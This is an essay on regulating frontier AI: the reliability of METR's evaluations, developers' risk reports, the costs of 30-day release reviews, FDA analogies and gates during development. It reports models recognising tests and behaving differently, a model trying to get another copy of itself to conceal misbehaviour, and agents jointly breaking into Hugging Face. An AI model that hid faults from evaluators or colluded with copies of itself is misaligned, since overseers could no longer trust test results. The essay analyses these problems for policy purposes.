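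METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but an outside test is supposed to provide evidence independent of the developer, and this one was inconclusive.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, put the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR had said only that the model did not reach "Critical", the level above "High". That statement would also be true of a model anywhere in the "High" range, so it did not confirm OpenAI's finding, though someone who read both documents quickly might think it did.

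### Tests that are too easy

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result gives a minimum for its ability but no maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in its original set, but such tasks are expensive to build. Someone has to pay a skilled person for three months to time a three-month task, or else estimate how long it takes.

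METR also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a test.

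Test errors can lead to false alarms. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. Naam argues similarly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

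A regulator could use this evidence to resist holding back a model just because it did well in an exam. The evidence is less reassuring about misuse, because a hacker doesn't need a model to be as dependable as an employee. A model that fails 99 times is still useful to a hacker if the hundredth attempt gets into a hospital's network. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

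### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are probably being tested, and may then behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

If dangerous models learn to behave well in tests, the share the tests catch might fall from 80% to 40%, as in the example above. The regulator would see only that the share of all models flagged had fallen from 13.5% to 11.5%, which looks like an improvement in safety.

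METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, where they could see how the model behaved during training and everyday work.

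Even an honest result may not hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to many agents working together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, so testing each one alone would have missed much of what made them dangerous.

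### Criteria, replication and access

A regulator can easily fix some of these problems by setting the criteria before anyone sees the results. If she decides in advance how to score cheating, nobody can later choose between 11 hours and 270 hours to suit the decision they wanted. Setting the criteria early also helps companies. In *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 after the government had restricted two companies' models, Dean Ball complains that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He argues that without a standard, the government will say no every time. Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity.

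Fixed criteria can't make a bad test good, and a company that knows the test can train its model to pass. A regulator could publish the scoring rules and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as schools do with exams.

A second test by another team can catch more dangerous models, but only if the two teams make different mistakes. In the example with good tests, ten dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass the first test. If the second test is just as good and its errors are independent, it catches eight of those ten, and the chance that a model with two passes is dangerous falls to about 0.3%. If all ten passed because they recognised the test, and they recognise the second one too, it catches none of them. In both cases, the second test wrongly flags about 85 more safe models.

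Wider access lets evaluators find different mistakes. They can test a version of the model without filters, read its reasoning, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in actual use. But wider access also means that more people learn the company's secrets and more computers hold sensitive data. A developer trying to protect its weights from professional thieves has good reason to object to copying them to an evaluator's office, though it could let the evaluator work on the developer's premises instead.

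### Can officials believe the reports?

California's SB 53 relies on frontier developers to write their own safety practices and disclose evidence about those practices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on research, history and simulations, had called this approach "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long study of how to make the approach work. Ziosi and twelve colleagues, with Scott Singer as lead writer, go through the law's components one at a time. They explain why each component matters, how SB 53 handles it, and what trade-offs officials face in putting it into practice.

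The study argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that harm may come first if they wait for proof. It presents SB 53 as a partial solution because the reports the law requires produce evidence for later laws. It considers the law a critical first step, but not a sufficient one. California still needs to build up the organisations that evaluate models and check companies' claims, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Officials also have to decide how much detail a safety framework must contain and which incident reports to look at first.

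These are sensible priorities, but they depend on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation had pointed out a year earlier that SB 53 contains no systematic way to check whether promises are kept. The state would have to learn of a broken promise from journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. Governor Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

The contributors' later jobs also show how scarce qualified people are. Since working on the study, one writer has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. A state that wants to check frontier developers has to recruit from the same small group as the developers, who can usually pay more.

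The best evidence on whether the reports are accurate comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, for which the company shared confidential material. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

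In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered an estimate above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

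Both reviews found that Anthropic had described uncertain evidence in a way that favoured its conclusion, as one would expect of any company writing about itself. Neither found that it had lied. An official with only the public documents could not have found the gap in August's report, and might not have thought to ask about it.

Evaluators also need several kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher can write code much faster and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A regulator who saw only the staff estimates would greatly overestimate the pace of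 development.

The public can't check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator who can keep it secret.

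OpenAI had even more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. A law could remove that right and still let the company ask evaluators to cut genuine secrets.

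### How long is thirty days?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the median lead at the frontier is roughly seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that, and two consecutive reviews would outlast it. To a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, even one review looks like losing most of the model's time as the best on the market.

But if its competitors go through the same review, the company keeps its lead, because everyone's release moves back by 30 days. It loses ground only to companies that the law doesn't cover or whose models the regulator reviews faster. Companies therefore have good reason to care about equal treatment and predictable deadlines, perhaps more than about the length of the review.

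A gate before release is also less of a burden than it seems, because the developer can use the finished model internally and start on the next one during the review. Each release comes 30 days late, but the delays don't add up. But with a gate before training, a company that trains three generations a year and has to stop for 30 days before each falls 90 days further behind every year, unless it can file early and do other useful work while it waits.

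The burden would also grow if companies released models more often. Ball's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that new models used to arrive every six to nine months and now arrive every three or four. Ball thought this could fall to one or two months if AI speeds up research. A 30-day review takes up a quarter to a third of the current cycle, but would take up half or all of a one- or two-month cycle. At the time, Ball opposed mandatory safety standards, mainly because he doubted that policymakers could write good ones.

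GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looked at 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation. Most of those 56 concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training.

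The longest wait for a leading model was for Claude 3 Opus. Europeans got the web version 71 days after Americans, though software developers could use it immediately. Delays have become rarer, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this is because companies got better at compliance and regulators made the rules clearer.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays. The study is a weak test of the Act, because the rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and officials could not yet enforce them. The rules also require only reporting, so the study can't show what a compulsory wait would do. But it suggests that uncertainty about the law can delay a product for longer than a 30-day review would.

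### Lives lost to slow and hasty drug approvals

Economists have studied this trade-off for much longer in medicine. When the FDA delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but they are hard to identify. The victims of a bad drug that it approves are easier to identify and get news coverage. Critics argue that this difference makes regulators too cautious.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and three colleagues, estimated that the faster approvals were worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The benefit figures are rough because they are converted from dollar estimates, but they suggest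 that the delays before 1992 had done great harm, and that the agency could shorten them without lowering its standards, mainly by employing enough people.

Approving a drug too soon can also do enormous harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Other painkillers were available, so a longer wait for Vioxx would have done most patients little harm.

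The right level of caution depends on what patients lose by waiting. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used a more elaborate version of the rule at the start of this section to analyze drug trials. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that a chance of roughly 25% would be better for patients with pancreatic cancer, which kills most of them quickly.

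A month's delay to an AI model is usually more like a month without Vioxx than a month without the only treatment for a deadly cancer, because customers can keep using the previous model. The delay could do more harm if the new model finds security holes that the old one misses, and defenders need to fix them before criminals get a similar model. A regulator could allow for this by letting hospitals and software companies use the model during the review. A bad drug injures the people who take it, but a dangerous model could injure millions who never used it, so a regulator can't tell from the drug figures how cautious to be about AI.

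### China, small companies and relocation

American companies worry that any delay will help China, and so do many people who want stricter rules, including Amodei. If the American lead is six months, a single 30-day delay would shorten it by at most a sixth. A delay at a gate before release would probably shorten it by much less, because American researchers can use the model while the public waits.

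Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they look for policies that do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and can't easily be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. They would start with more transparency, a more capable government and a longer lead over China. They also think officials should agree now on how much automation of AI research would be dangerous, so that they can slow the riskiest work if necessary. A report-only gate meets these criteria fairly easily, but a compulsory wait for every large model doesn't, because it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones.

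Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a review and an audit cost $2 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it and one with $50 million pays 4%. Waiting is also worse for a company with one product and eight months of cash than for one that can keep selling last year's model. In NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Jeremy Kudon, who represents a group of start-ups, objects that they would have to spend money they need for their products on lawyers and lobbyists.

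The Illinois bill Kudon was criticising put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so most start-ups would not have to pay for its audits. He replied that $500 million will not seem like much as the industry grows, and that small companies could become "frontier" developers by building on large open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the bill. Their support may show that the companies take the risks seriously, that the duties are light, or that they prefer one set of rules they can easily afford. The bill's supporters worried about a different kind of entrenchment. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania asked whether modest rules like these would lead to stronger ones or become the permanent standard.

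Licensing can also protect established companies if they help to decide who gets a licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the licensed auditors in the June draft of the federal bill. But it saw an advantage in private auditors, because they would make it harder for officials to block a disfavoured company's model by inventing a safety problem.

Companies are more likely to withhold a product than to move. In the GovAI data, they launched later in Europe, and moving the head office would not have helped, because European rules apply to anyone who sells there. An American release gate would work the same way, and few developers could afford to give up American customers. A gate before training gives companies a stronger reason to relocate, since they could train a model abroad and then sell it in the United States. Congress could prevent this by requiring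 companies to prove, before selling a model, that its training met American standards.

### Reviewing a model during development

Critics of compulsory gates are right that the tests are poor, the reviewers are few and most of the models the gates stop will be safe. A government with this power may also use it badly. The Cato Institute and Ball both cite June 2026, when officials with no published standard forced Anthropic to suspend its models.

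Supporters of gates instead conclude from the same month's events that if officials are going to stop models anyway, companies and the public are better off with written standards, a fair procedure and tests that developers did not design for themselves. According to ARI, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, so the United States already had something like a licensing system, but without rules. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. Cato also wants rules known in advance, but prefers disclosure and private audits to having officials vet each model before release.

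Moving the review earlier could narrow the disagreement. In November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set the baseline standards and could order an emergency shutdown. Independent testers would examine a model while the developer was still building it, rather than first receiving it when the company was ready to sell.

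Suppose reviewers get a nearly finished version of a model 20 days before training ends. They can use that time for the slow work, such as a trial with biology graduates, and then spend ten days checking the final version. The review still takes 30 days but delays release by only ten. If the cost of delay falls in proportion, from $100 million to $33 million, the loss that justifies holding a flagged model falls from $340 million to about $110 million. A shorter delay therefore justifies more caution, and the company loses less each time the tests are wrong.

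Evaluators would have to be present anyway to see how a model behaves outside tests. But they might test a version that differs from the one released, because a developer can change a model a lot in the last weeks of reinforcement learning and may not add the filters until shortly before release. The evaluators would need to repeat their most important tests on the final version, and they would need a rule that paused the review period if the developer changed the model again.

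Reviewers who have worked with the engineers for months may also find it hard to recommend a hold in the final week, when the company has already told its customers the launch date.
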